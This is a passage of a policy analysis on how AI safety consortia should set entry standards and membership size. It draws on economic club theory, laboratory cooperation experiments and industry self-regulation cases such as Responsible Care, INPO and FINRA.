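| Total pollution | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Leaving out the reluctant country raises total pollution by 59%. Part of the increase comes from that country, but three of the remaining members also cut less than before. They were willing to make deep cuts in exchange for the reluctant country's modest cut, and they have less reason to without it.

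The reluctant country would prefer to stay out, because it would benefit from the others' cuts without making any. It joins only because the model requires every invited country to accept before the treaty takes effect. Gilligan acknowledged this limitation. In Barrett's model, the others can carry on without a firm that leaves, so a reluctant firm might well leave.

A shared evaluation standard fits parts of both models. Every developer has to use the same method, since results aren't comparable if one gives its AI system ten attempts at a task and another gives it one. Gilligan acknowledged that the purpose of some agreements is to set a single common policy. The amount of testing can differ, though. One developer might run the common tests every month and another only before a release, and the second could join without making the first do less. Safeguards and the length of release delays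 can also differ between firms in this way.

Broad membership threatens the rigor of testing mainly when members disagree about how demanding the testing method itself should be. A developer with weak safeguards may want an easier test, and if the consortium has only one test, every member gets the easier one. Publishing both a basic and a harder version would avoid some of this, but would make it less clear what passing means.

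There is a good case for easy entry when members only want comparable measurements. *The strength of weakness* (2020) describes "pseudo-clubs" in climate policy, groups with fluid membership and small benefits. They ask little of members and hardly punish anyone, so they can attract many users and spread a common way of measuring greenhouse gases. But measuring emissions doesn't reduce them, just as testing a model doesn't make it safe.

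Secrecy is closer to the model of Downs and colleagues because it depends on the member with the weakest security. A consortium therefore can't let its most reluctant member choose a lower level of security. This makes Gilligan's argument for breadth much stronger for promises about testing than for access to unpublished attacks.

### Strict standards need strict checks

Written requirements matter only if members meet them. Potoski and Prakash analysed this problem using ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for how firms manage their effects on the environment. They treated the firms that adopt it as a club whose members pay to meet the standard and in return share a good reputation that outsiders can't use.

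In their book, Prakash and Potoski separated a firm's decision to join a club from its later decision to follow the rules or shirk. The strictness of the standards affects the first decision, and monitoring and enforcement affect the second. A club can have strict or lenient standards, with or without monitoring and enforcement, which makes four combinations.

| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
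|---|---|---|
| Strict standards | Members save a lot by shirking, so the good name may not last | Membership is costly and means the most to outsiders |
| Lenient standards | Joining is easy and says little about a firm | Many firms can join and reliably do a little |

Strict standards usually need better monitoring than lenient ones. Suppose membership is worth 80 and meeting a strict standard costs 50, so a firm that complies gains 30. A firm that joins but doesn't comply gains the full 80 unless the club catches and expels it first. If the club catches half of these shirkers, shirking is worth 40 on average, which is more than the 30 from complying, so firms will shirk. To deter them, the club has to catch more than 62.5% of shirkers, the cost of complying divided by the value of membership. For a lenient standard that costs 10 and makes membership worth 30, catching just over a third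 is enough.

A consortium that makes its standard stricter without improving its checks could therefore end up with less compliance. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* compared more than 400 programmes and concluded that weak monitoring and enforcement let firms shirk even where standards are strict. Monitoring costs members money too. *Regulation by Reputation* studied 224 clubs that non-profits join to show they are well run, and found stringent monitoring and penalties more likely in those that focus on fundraising or offer certification, where members most need outsiders to believe them.

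Stricter standards probably also mean fewer members. *The Voluntary Environmentalists* hypothesises that demanding standards earn more goodwill but cost more to meet. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash looked for this tension in voluntary programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The programmes that offered firms the most relief from regulation had the fewest members, which Coglianese and Nash attributed to the agency asking more of applicants when the reward was bigger. An AI consortium could likewise offer something very valuable and still remain small for years.

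### Firms can choose who judges them

A developer that dislikes one group's requirements may be able to join another. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, studied how the owner of a technology chooses among organisations that could certify it. The chosen certifier examines the technology, may demand changes, and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse a technology, but its endorsement persuades more users.

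Suppose a strict body approves half of all applicants and its endorsement is worth 100, while a lenient body approves 90% and its endorsement is worth 40. An unknown developer expects 50 from the strict body and 36 from the lenient one, so it should choose the strict one. If customers already trust a developer, the lenient endorsement might win most of them over and be worth 70. That developer expects 63 from the lenient body, so it should choose that one.

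This agrees with Lerner and Tirole's theoretical result that the more attractive a technology already is, the friendlier the certifier its owner chooses and the fewer concessions the owner makes to users. A famous AI developer may choose a lenient group because its reputation is good enough without joining a strict one, so outsiders can't assume that the group with the best-known members has the toughest requirements.

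*Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) found that, in the simplest version of its model, a standards body certifies effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. That condition is harder to meet for a consortium funded and governed by its members, because applicants and judges are in the same business.

*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models sellers that turn to a less demanding certifier after a stricter one rejects them. Certifiers may keep rejections secret, partly because applicants fear the stigma. Customers then can't tell which sellers in the lower tier were rejected higher up, so they suspect all of them. If a strict AI consortium kept its rejections secret, a careful university laboratory that joined only an open group might look as if it had been rejected.

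The comparison with certifiers is imperfect because most AI consortia, including NIST's, don't endorse products. Customers may still treat membership as an endorsement.

### The developers left outside

The arguments so far for strict entry concern the quality of the group, but the public cares more about the total danger from all developers, including those the group turned away. A strict consortium may consist of firms that were already careful, while the developers most likely to cause harm have no access to its tests or advice. Koremenos and colleagues gave a related reason for inclusion, that excluded countries might evade or undermine the rules.

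Suppose five careful developers would each cause one serious incident a year, and a careless one would cause ten. A strict agreement among the five careful developers would halve their incidents, leaving 12.5 a year in total. If admitting the sixth meant weakening the agreement until it prevented only 30% of each member's incidents, the total would be 10.5. The broader agreement would be better, even though each careful developer would prevent fewer of its own incidents. It would remain better as long as it prevented more than a sixth of each member's incidents.

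But the sixth developer might join and ignore the rules. The total would then be 13.5, worse than if the consortium had kept it out. The developer could also leak what it learned or use the consortium's name to reassure customers. The case for admitting risky developers depends heavily on whether the consortium can check what they do after they join. If it can't, it has good reason to set strict entry requirements.

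Supporters of strict entry can also reply that exclusion gives a careless developer a reason to improve, as the WTO's and NATO's entry conditions do for countries that want to join. This works only on developers that want to join, and one that gives away its models, or whose customers don't care about safety, may not.

Members may also write requirements to protect themselves from competition. Google could easily afford a $5 million audit, but a start-up with an excellent safety team might not be able to. Requiring the audit would separate rich firms from poor ones as well as careful firms from careless ones, and an outsider who sees only that the standard is strict can't tell which effect the members wanted. Competition law limits how far rivals can go in keeping one another out, but many requirements plausibly serve safety as well as members' commercial interests.

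It would be reason for suspicion if, for example, a consortium exempted existing members from a new requirement or set a condition that serves none of the four purposes. A minimum company size, for instance, is weak evidence of whether a firm keeps secrets or tests its models. There is less reason for suspicion if someone other than the applicant's competitors decides who passes, though that person still needs enough technical knowledge to judge.

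Tiered membership could reduce the conflict between keeping attacks secret and reaching more developers. A consortium might let any developer use its test methods and receive instructions for fixing known weaknesses, while showing unpublished attacks only to firms that pass a security audit. This would help careless developers that want to improve, but it would do much less about those that don't, because nobody could make them run the tests.

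## Laboratory experiments on group size and controlled entry

Economists have tested parts of this theory by paying people, mostly students, to play simple games in groups. An experimenter can change the group's size and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with a real consortium. Most of these experiments use either the public goods game, in which each player gains by contributing less, or the weakest-link game, in which players want to make an effort but may not trust everyone else to do the same.

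### The public goods game

Each player receives some tokens and divides them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account is worth 1 to its owner. A token in the group account is worth a smaller amount, say 0.3, to every member of the group, including the contributor. Economists call this amount the marginal per capita return, or "individual return" for short.

At an individual return of 0.3, a player gets back 0.3 for each token contributed. The group as a whole gets 1.2 if it has four members and 2.4 if it has eight. Each player therefore earns most by contributing nothing, even though the group does best when everyone contributes everything.

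Olson and his critics disagreed, in effect, about what happens to each member's return as a group grows. If a contributed token produces a fixed total of 3, each member gets 0.75 in a group of four but only 0.3 in a group of ten. If sharing the benefit doesn't use it up, as with a test report, each of the ten can still get 0.75. Isaac and Walker tested both cases with groups of four and ten in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988). They found that larger groups did worse when the individual return fell, but they found no significant effect of group size alone.

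Ten people may be too few to show how a large group behaves, so Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) tested groups of up to 100 in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students. They couldn't seat or pay that many people at once, so in most of the experiments each round lasted several days and students earned up to three points on their course grade.

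Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015), in *Cooperation in small groups*, ran the game with 364 students at the University of Nottingham and included groups of two and three. They also used the original data from earlier studies to recalculate those studies' averages. The table gives the average share of tokens players contributed over all rounds.

| Experiment | Individual return | 2 members | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
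|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker | 0.3 | | | 13% | | 29% | | |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.3 | | | 18% | | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.3 | | | 11% | 23% | | | |
| Isaac and Walker | 0.75 | | | 50% | | 46% | | |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.75 | | | 43% | | 44% | 39% | 38% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.75 | 72% | 55% | 65% | 49% | | | |

At the low return, larger groups contributed more in all three experiments. When Nosenzo and colleagues reanalysed Isaac and Walker's data, even that experiment's increase from 13% to 29% was statistically significant. At the high return, contributions hardly changed with group size in the two older experiments. In the newest one, they generally fell as groups got larger, although groups of four contributed more than groups of three.

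Attendance may explain some of the increase at the low return, because Isaac and colleagues counted a student who missed a round as contributing nothing. In the later rounds, 35% to 45% of students in groups of 100 missed each round, compared with as many as 60% in groups of four with the low return. But attendance can't explain the whole increase. Isaac and colleagues also ran three cash experiments with groups of 40, each in a single session linking two universities, and those groups contributed even more than the groups playing for grades.

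### Why the effect changes direction

A larger group gives a player who cares even a little about the others more reason to contribute, because each token helps more people. A player who contributes to encourage the others also needs a smaller response from each of them to recover the loss. If each token returns 0.3 to every member, a player who contributes one loses 0.7 and needs the others to contribute about 2.3 tokens in total to make up for it. That is 0.78 tokens from each of the other three members in a group of four, but only 0.02 from each of the other 99 in a group of 100.

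Isaac and colleagues tested this idea with groups of 40 and an individual return of 0.03. At that return, a member who contributes one token breaks even only if the others contribute an average of 0.83 tokens each. Contributions fell to the low levels seen in small groups with a return of 0.3, as the idea predicted. The idea doesn't explain why contributions in groups of 40 and 100 were about the same at a return of 0.3 as at 0.75.

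But cooperation is also harder to sustain in a larger group. Many people contribute only as long as others do, so one player who contributes nothing can start a decline. If one person in ten contributes nothing, a pair has a 19% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of eight has a 57% chance. If this "bad apple" explanation is right, a group that could keep such people out would lose much less cooperation by growing.

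Nosenzo and colleagues saw both effects. At the low return, players contributed 52% of their tokens in the first round in groups of eight and 40% in groups of four, and contributions then fell steadily in both. At the high return, contributions started at 71% to 77% in groups of every size but fell faster in the larger ones. They concluded that size helps when cooperation starts low, because there is plenty of room to improve, and hurts when it starts high. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, having expected the direction of the effect to depend on group size itself, so it needs a separate test.

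Nosenzo and colleagues cite Jennifer Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 experiments, which found that larger groups contributed slightly more, but the result was significant only at the 10% level.

A lower contribution rate doesn't necessarily make members worse off. At the high return, players contributed 72% of their tokens in pairs and 49% in groups of eight. Those averages imply that players earned about 1.4 for each token received in pairs and about 3.5 in groups of eight, where seven other people were also contributing. Members can end up worse off if growth dilutes the benefit. When Isaac and Walker's groups went from four members to ten and the return fell from 0.75 to 0.3, contributions fell from 50% to 29% and earnings per token fell from about 2.0 to 1.6.

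Joint testing fits this game fairly well, since an institute that tests a model can use the results along with everyone else. In information sharing, a firm that reports a jailbreak already knows about it, so its own report brings it almost no direct return. In the laboratory, larger groups did better when individual returns were low. This conflicts with the theoretical case for keeping secrets within a small group, but the game has no secrets, and players can harm each other only by contributing nothing.

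Experiments in which students play competing companies are closer to the situation of AI developers. Nosenzo and colleagues describe one by Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) with markets of two to five firms. Pairs of firms often kept output low and prices high, while larger groups competed harder. Cooperation here means collusion at customers' expense, so customers benefit when it breaks down. Still, the result suggests that rivals find joint restraint harder as their number grows, which could matter if a consortium asks developers to delay a release.

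### The weakest-link game

In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7, and everyone's payoff depends partly on the lowest choice in the group. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) uses a version in which each extra unit of effort costs a player 10 cents, and each extra unit in the group's minimum earns every player 20 cents. Each player earns 90 cents if everyone chooses 7 and 30 cents if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 loses 30 cents.

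Nobody gains by free riding in this game. If the others all choose 7, the best reply is 7. But a player who thinks somebody might choose 1 has good reason to choose 1 too, and somebody is more likely to choose 1 in a larger group.

Suppose the other players will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 1 guarantees 30 cents, so choosing 7 is better only if the chance that all the others will choose 7 is more than 50%. If each other player has a 95% chance of choosing 7, a player in a pair should choose 7. In a group of fifteen, the chance that all fourteen others will choose 7 is 49%, so a player should choose 1 despite being 95% confident in each of them.

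Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, were the first to study this game in the laboratory. By Weber's account, 12 of their 14 fixed pairs reached the best outcome, with both players choosing 7. In all seven of their groups of 14 to 16 people, the minimum choice was 1 in every round after the third. Weber combined their fifth-round results with those from later experiments.

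| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | At least one player chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Group size matters far more in the weakest-link game than in the public goods game, and most of the harm occurs as groups grow from two members to six. Secrecy is a weakest-link problem, so the table, taken literally, suggests that the six firms in the Frontier Model Forum would soon stop putting effort into security.

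These results may not carry over to the forum, because its members can talk to each other and the players in the experiment couldn't. Weber cites evidence that communication helps small groups, though it seems to help large ones less. AI firms also have their own reasons to keep secrets safe, so a firm that spends more on security than its partners doesn't waste all of the extra money.

### Growing from a pair

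If pairs nearly always succeed and groups of twelve nearly always fail, a group might do better by starting as a pair and growing. Weber tested this with groups of twelve students. In five control sessions, all twelve played from the start, and the minimum fell to 1 every time. In twelve other sessions, two students played several rounds alone, and then the rest joined, almost always one at a time, on a schedule everyone knew.

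In nine of the growing groups, the students waiting to join sat in the room and saw the minimum after each round. When these groups first reached twelve members, their minimums were 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. No group of twelve had reached a minimum of 7 in the earlier experiments. In the other three groups, newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing about past rounds. The minimum in all three had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members.

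The evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. If each session counts as one observation, the difference between groups with informed newcomers and either of the other two types is only weakly significant, and only three sessions had uninformed newcomers. Slow growth also failed completely in a third of the sessions where newcomers had seen the history.

The explanation is still plausible. It depends on expectations, whereas the models of sequential admission depend on votes. A newcomer who had seen ten rounds at 7 expected another, and the existing members knew this. When newcomers had seen no earlier rounds, the existing members had to guess what the newcomers would do, so both sides had reason to be cautious.

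A consortium could copy part of this by letting applicants attend meetings or read past reports before they join. But Weber announced the true minimum after every round, and no AI consortium can do the same for its weakest member's security. A consortium might be able to circulate audit results instead, which would be less reliable but better than nothing.

It may also be hard to grow a group slowly enough. In a related experiment, Weber let one student in each session decide how fast the group grew. All four of these managers added people too quickly at first, and the minimum fell. Two started again more slowly and ended with groups of twelve playing at 6 and 7.

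A planned schedule may not be necessary. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let players of a weakest-link game leave their group or merge it with another. The game was designed so that larger groups were more productive. Most communities ended up with large groups making high effort. These grew out of small groups that had first established a norm of maximum effort, and players who initially doubted the norm eventually followed it.

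### Admitting less cooperative members

The weakest-link game is an easy test of slow growth because players who expect high effort from others want to provide it too. *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry* (Ranehill, Schneider and Weber, 2014) used a harder test, with a public goods game and newcomers who had a poor record.

In one experiment, 252 students played a round in sets of six. The two who had contributed most in each set then formed one group, and the other four formed another. Over the next ten rounds, the pairs contributed an average of 15.9 of their 20 tokens and the groups of four contributed 5.4. The four then joined the pair, either all at once or one at a time, every second round, depending on the version of the experiment.

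The design gave the pair a good reason to want more members. Each token put in the group account became 1.31 tokens in a pair and 2 tokens in a group of six, and the members split the total equally. If everyone contributed everything, each player would earn about 26 tokens in a pair and 40 in a group of six.

| Average per player and round | All four join at once | One joins at a time |
|---|---|---|
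| Pair's contribution just before anyone joins | 10.0 | 15.5 |
| Contribution in the full group of six, rounds 21 to 26 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| Earnings in the full group of six, rounds 21 to 26 | 25.7 | 29.7 |

The first row is the most surprising, because nobody had joined yet. The pairs had only learned how the newcomers would arrive, and those expecting all four at once had already cut their contributions. A consortium that announces a large expansion could therefore lose contributions from existing members before it admits anyone.

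Slow entry also changed the newcomers' behaviour. In their old group, they had contributed about 3 tokens each. After joining one at a time, they contributed almost 9 on average in the full group of six, compared with just under 5 when they had all arrived together. This is evidence against assuming that a careless applicant will stay careless. But the newcomers still contributed less than the original members and earned more, and contributions in both versions fell further by the end. With only 14 sets of six in each version, the differences in the group of six are marginally significant.

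In a third version, the members voted on how many people to admit, and the median vote set the number. Every pair admitted at least one person, but the most common final size was three, and only three of the fourteen groups reached six. Average earnings, including those of people left outside, were about the same as when all four joined at once.

The groups that stopped at three members contributed 15.4 tokens per player, while those that grew to six contributed 2.8. Most of that difference probably isn't due to size, because the pairs that later grew to six had been contributing much less before anyone joined. Uncooperative groups admitted more newcomers than cooperative ones, which admitted very few.

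Newly admitted members voted to admit somebody only 16% of the time, compared with 41% for original members. If consortium members behave the same way, a group that gives each new member a vote on admissions may stop growing well before it reaches its best size.

### Choosing members by their record

Ranehill and colleagues told players each group's average contribution but never any individual's. They also chose newcomers at random, so the original members could not pick the best candidates or expel the worst. The experiment therefore tested only the speed of entry, not the effect of entry criteria.

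Other experiments do let players use each other's records. Page, Putterman and Unel (2005) let players choose their partners. Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2008) studied groups that formed and grew through the players' own choices, and Charness and Yang, in a 2008 working paper, allowed exclusion, exit and mergers. According to Ranehill and colleagues, mechanisms like these help sustain cooperation, including in growing groups, but only if members can see how individuals behaved in the past.

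That condition holds better in joint testing, where it is easy to see when a member skips its share of the work, than in information sharing, where expelling firms that report nothing would also punish those that had nothing to report. Admitting members slowly doesn't depend on tracking what each one contributes, so it is more useful for groups that share confidential information.

### Students and rival firms

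The players in these games mostly have the same number of tokens and the same payoffs, while AI developers differ in both resources and payoffs. Olson's point about dominant members suggests that this inequality could make a real group more productive than a laboratory group of the same size.

Laboratory games also have a known last round, and people contribute less as it approaches. Isaac and colleagues ran a few longer games with groups of ten and found that contributions fell more slowly when more rounds remained. In a game of 60 rounds, players contributed 51% of their tokens at the start and 19% at the end. Members of a consortium usually expect to keep meeting indefinitely, so their cooperation would probably fade more slowly than contributions do in ten-round games.

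Other differences bias the experiments in favor of large groups. A player can hold back but can't leak or misuse what others contribute, as an AI firm could. The games also pay players for their own earnings, regardless of what others earn, while a developer may withhold a finding because it would help a competitor. The finding that larger groups do better when the individual return is low is therefore weak support for enlarging a group that shares secrets. It is better support for enlarging a group that writes test methods, where a new member can usually do no worse than waste the others' time.

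## Entry standards and expulsion in industry self-regulation

Some industries have policed themselves for decades, so researchers can study how firms respond to entry standards and the threat of expulsion. The chemical industry, nuclear power and stockbroking are useful to compare because leaving the group has different consequences in each. A chemical company loses its trade association membership, a reactor operator would still have to satisfy its insurer and its regulator, and a broker loses its business.

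### Responsible Care

The trade association of American chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls also showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could suffer for a careless firm's accident.

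Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which included more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. One code required firms to keep reducing their waste. King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could have met that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress each year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

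King and Lenox tested whether a programme like this could work. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories must report their releases of listed chemicals, to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Adding up unweighted pounds would have been misleading, because the register covers both phosgene, a chemical weapon, and food colouring. They then estimated how much a typical plant of a given size and product would release each year, and counted a plant as dirty if it released more than this, even if its branch of the industry was clean.

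Members were dirtier than non-members by this measure, and they also worked in dirtier branches of the industry. This is weak evidence of adverse selection, because most firms that belonged in 1990 had presumably joined the association before Responsible Care existed, so they can't have joined to use the program to disguise poor performance. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, and they too were dirtier than firms that stayed out, though the link was weaker. Firms that left during those years were also dirtier than outsiders, so there was no sign of clean members leaving to protect their reputations.

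Members also improved more slowly. King and Lenox estimate that the annual rate of emissions cuts rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among firms outside the programme, but by only about 2 points among members.

The safest conclusion is that membership in Responsible Care didn't make a firm clean up faster than its competitors, which doesn't mean that the programme made its members worse. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself in other years, the programme no longer had a statistically significant effect, although that test relied on the few firms that joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. And the programme may have led non-members to improve too, for example by drawing campaigners' attention to them. If it had halved every firm's emissions, a comparison of members with non-members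 would have found no effect.

King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. A firm could join, gain some protection from lawsuits and campaigners, and do little in return, because outsiders could rarely see whether it followed the codes. Their explanation fits the theory of voluntary clubs. But every member faced the same weak sanctions, so the study alone can't show that stronger ones would have made a difference.

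### Four trade associations with different rules

One way to test that explanation is to compare programmes that treat their members differently, as Lenox and Nash did in 2003 with four trade-association programmes and more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Lenox (2003) summarised the results in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*. More polluting firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that didn't comply, and the less successful ones did not.

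Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, described how four programmes in these industries checked and punished their members around the year 2000.

| Programme | Compulsory for the association's members? | Outside checks | Strongest penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical manufacturers) | Yes | Optional | Disclosure to other members | Nash |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Yes | Compulsory, every three years | Expulsion | Nash |
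| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forest and paper companies) | Yes | Optional | Expulsion | Nash |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textile manufacturers) | No, and about a third took part | None | Peer pressure | Nash |

The distributors' association had the clearest record of expelling firms. It expelled three in 1995, after it began requiring firms to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and nine more after it voted in 1998 to require on-site audits. All twelve had refused to take part in the checks. The association was more lenient with firms that failed an audit. By April 2000, auditors had visited more than 120 distributors and found three whose management systems needed a second check. The rules gave such firms a year to correct the problems.

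An AI consortium could copy this approach fairly easily. A developer can dispute a judgement that its safety work isn't good enough, but it has much less room to dispute whether it let the auditors in. But the distributors' association kept the names of the expelled firms secret, so a customer couldn't tell an expelled distributor from one that had never applied. This must have made expulsion less of a threat.

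Expulsion may not explain why some programmes attracted cleaner firms. Distributors accepted audits largely because chemical manufacturers were already inspecting them, each in its own way, and could stop supplying them. That pressure might have improved the distributors even if their association had never expelled anyone. An association whose members are already clean may also find it easier to adopt an expulsion rule, because fewer would vote against it. Four programmes in different industries are too few to separate these explanations, and Lenox presented the role of expulsion as speculation.

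Nash suspected that large firms enforce a code better on their trading partners than on each other. She cited 1995 interviews at 16 mid-sized chemical companies. Some said Responsible Care had changed little inside the firm, but all 16 had set up audits of their chemical carriers, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. In AI, a cloud provider or a large customer might be able to put similar pressure on a developer, whether or not it belongs to a consortium.

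Weak enforcement can also discourage careful firms from joining. Lenox described "loners", firms that reduce their pollution without joining a programme, and suggested that membership of Responsible Care might have damaged the reputation of a small, clean company. If careful AI developers stay out of a consortium for the same reason, outsiders would be wrong to treat non-membership as a sign of carelessness.

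### Pollution and accidents

Later studies tried harder to account for firms choosing whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence a firm's decision to join but should have no direct effect on pollution at a given plant. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used the characteristics of the firm's other plants as instruments. If a company joins because of trouble at its Texas plant, its Ohio plant belongs to the programme for reasons that have little to do with the Ohio plant's own emissions, so comparing it with similar plants outside the programme is fairer.

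The same two economists studied accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) and reached a more favourable conclusion.

| Study | Years | Sample | Plants or firms in Responsible Care, compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996 | 3,606 plants, about 1,500 firms | Reduced toxic emissions no faster, and possibly more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1988–2001 | 3,278 plants, 1,759 firms | Polluted more |
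| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | 2,963 plants, 1,867 firms | Had fewer accidents |

The results on accidents and pollution may both be right. An explosion can destroy a firm's own plant and injure its own workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the losses from accidents in the US chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Firms may therefore follow good advice on preventing accidents without being forced to. If so, an AI consortium without sanctions would be most useful where members already want to do what it recommends, such as repairing a known weakness in their models, and least useful where it asks them for a sacrifice, such as delaying a release.

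The accident study used regulatory pressure over pollution to predict which firms would join. This method assumes that the pressure affects accidents only through membership, which is hard to check. A firm under pressure might also hire better engineers, who could prevent accidents whether or not the firm joined.

### What changed with certification

Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for every participant in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. All three studies end before that change, so their results describe the programme when its checks were weaker.

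The association had tightened those checks gradually. From 1994, members could ask for outside verification, and about half had done so by July 2000. According to Nash, the verifiers checked that a firm had a written plan for transport accidents, for example, but not whether the plan worked, and the firm decided who saw the report. Ford, which had told its main suppliers to get certified to the environmental standard ISO 14001, wanted a more independent audit.

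In 1996 the association also began telling a committee of its board which firms were lagging. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, so a programme can lose members without expelling any.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association answered criticism based on King and Lenox's research by saying that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system. It had also added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King later cited a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

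Certification gives outsiders more reason to trust members, but it can be hard to tell whether it changes how members behave. Suppose 90 members release 10 units of pollution each and another ten release 50 each, for an average of 14. If those ten quit to avoid the audit, the average falls to 10, although no plant has become cleaner. A fair test would keep counting the firms that left. An AI consortium that introduced an audit would face the same problem if it judged the audit by the average safety of its remaining members.

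### Nuclear operators

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that operates a US power reactor belongs to it. Review teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant and report privately to its managers. INPO also rates the plants, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

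Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The title refers to nuclear plant operators, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

Confidential reviews give a plant manager less reason to hide faults, but they may not be enough on their own. King and Lenox concluded from Responsible Care that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". When private criticism fails, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order a plant to shut down. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given its own assessment to the NRC, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

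This helps explain why nearly universal membership worked. INPO didn't need to keep weak operators out, because it could find their faults after they joined, and they couldn't escape by leaving, since they would still have needed a licence and insurance. Excluding the weakest operator would have been a mistake, because an accident there would have hurt all the others. Operators also had little reason to fear helping a competitor, because regulation limited competition between them. A utility in Ohio that learned to maintain its pumps better was unlikely to take customers from one in Florida.

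AI developers share some of this risk, since a disaster involving one developer's model would probably lead to tougher laws for all of them. But they compete for the same customers and researchers, so a review team from a rival firm might learn something commercially valuable. No US agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, and developers don't share an insurer that sets their premiums by a safety rating. If an AI consortium copied INPO's confidential reviews without these other conditions, a developer could ignore a critical report.

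Unlike Responsible Care, INPO includes every operator, so researchers don't have to worry about which firms chose to join, but they have no outsiders to compare with members. Reactor safety might have improved after 1979 because the NRC tightened its rules or because operators gained experience. The case shows that an industry can keep up peer reviews for years under a strong regulator, but it is much weaker evidence of how many accidents those reviews prevented.

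### Brokers and FINRA

Brokers have even less choice about joining, because US law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules. FINRA has a little over 3,000 member firms, more than ten times as many organisations as NIST's consortium had at its launch.

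A new firm has to show FINRA that it has enough capital, qualified staff and a workable system for supervising them. FINRA's staff study the business plan and interview the applicant, then approve the application, reject it, or admit the firm with restrictions on its activities. A firm or person with a serious record, such as a recent conviction for fraud, generally can't take part without special permission.

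After admitting a firm, FINRA examines it periodically, and more often if it is riskier. If it finds violations, it can bring a disciplinary case that ends in a fine, a suspension or expulsion. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Expulsion from FINRA usually ends a firm's brokerage business, whereas a company expelled from the chemical association could have kept making chemicals. This makes FINRA's threat much stronger, but it also makes a mistaken or unfair decision more harmful. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably couldn't lawfully hold that power without prior government review. An AI body with the power to stop a developer from selling its models would probably face similar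 legal challenges.

FINRA can be so large partly because its members don't have to share secrets or agree on each decision. Its staff examine firms one at a time, so the work grows roughly with the number of members rather than the number of pairs of members. This is encouraging for a large body that tests AI models, but it offers little guidance to a group whose members exchange unpublished attacks, because FINRA members don't see each other's examination files.

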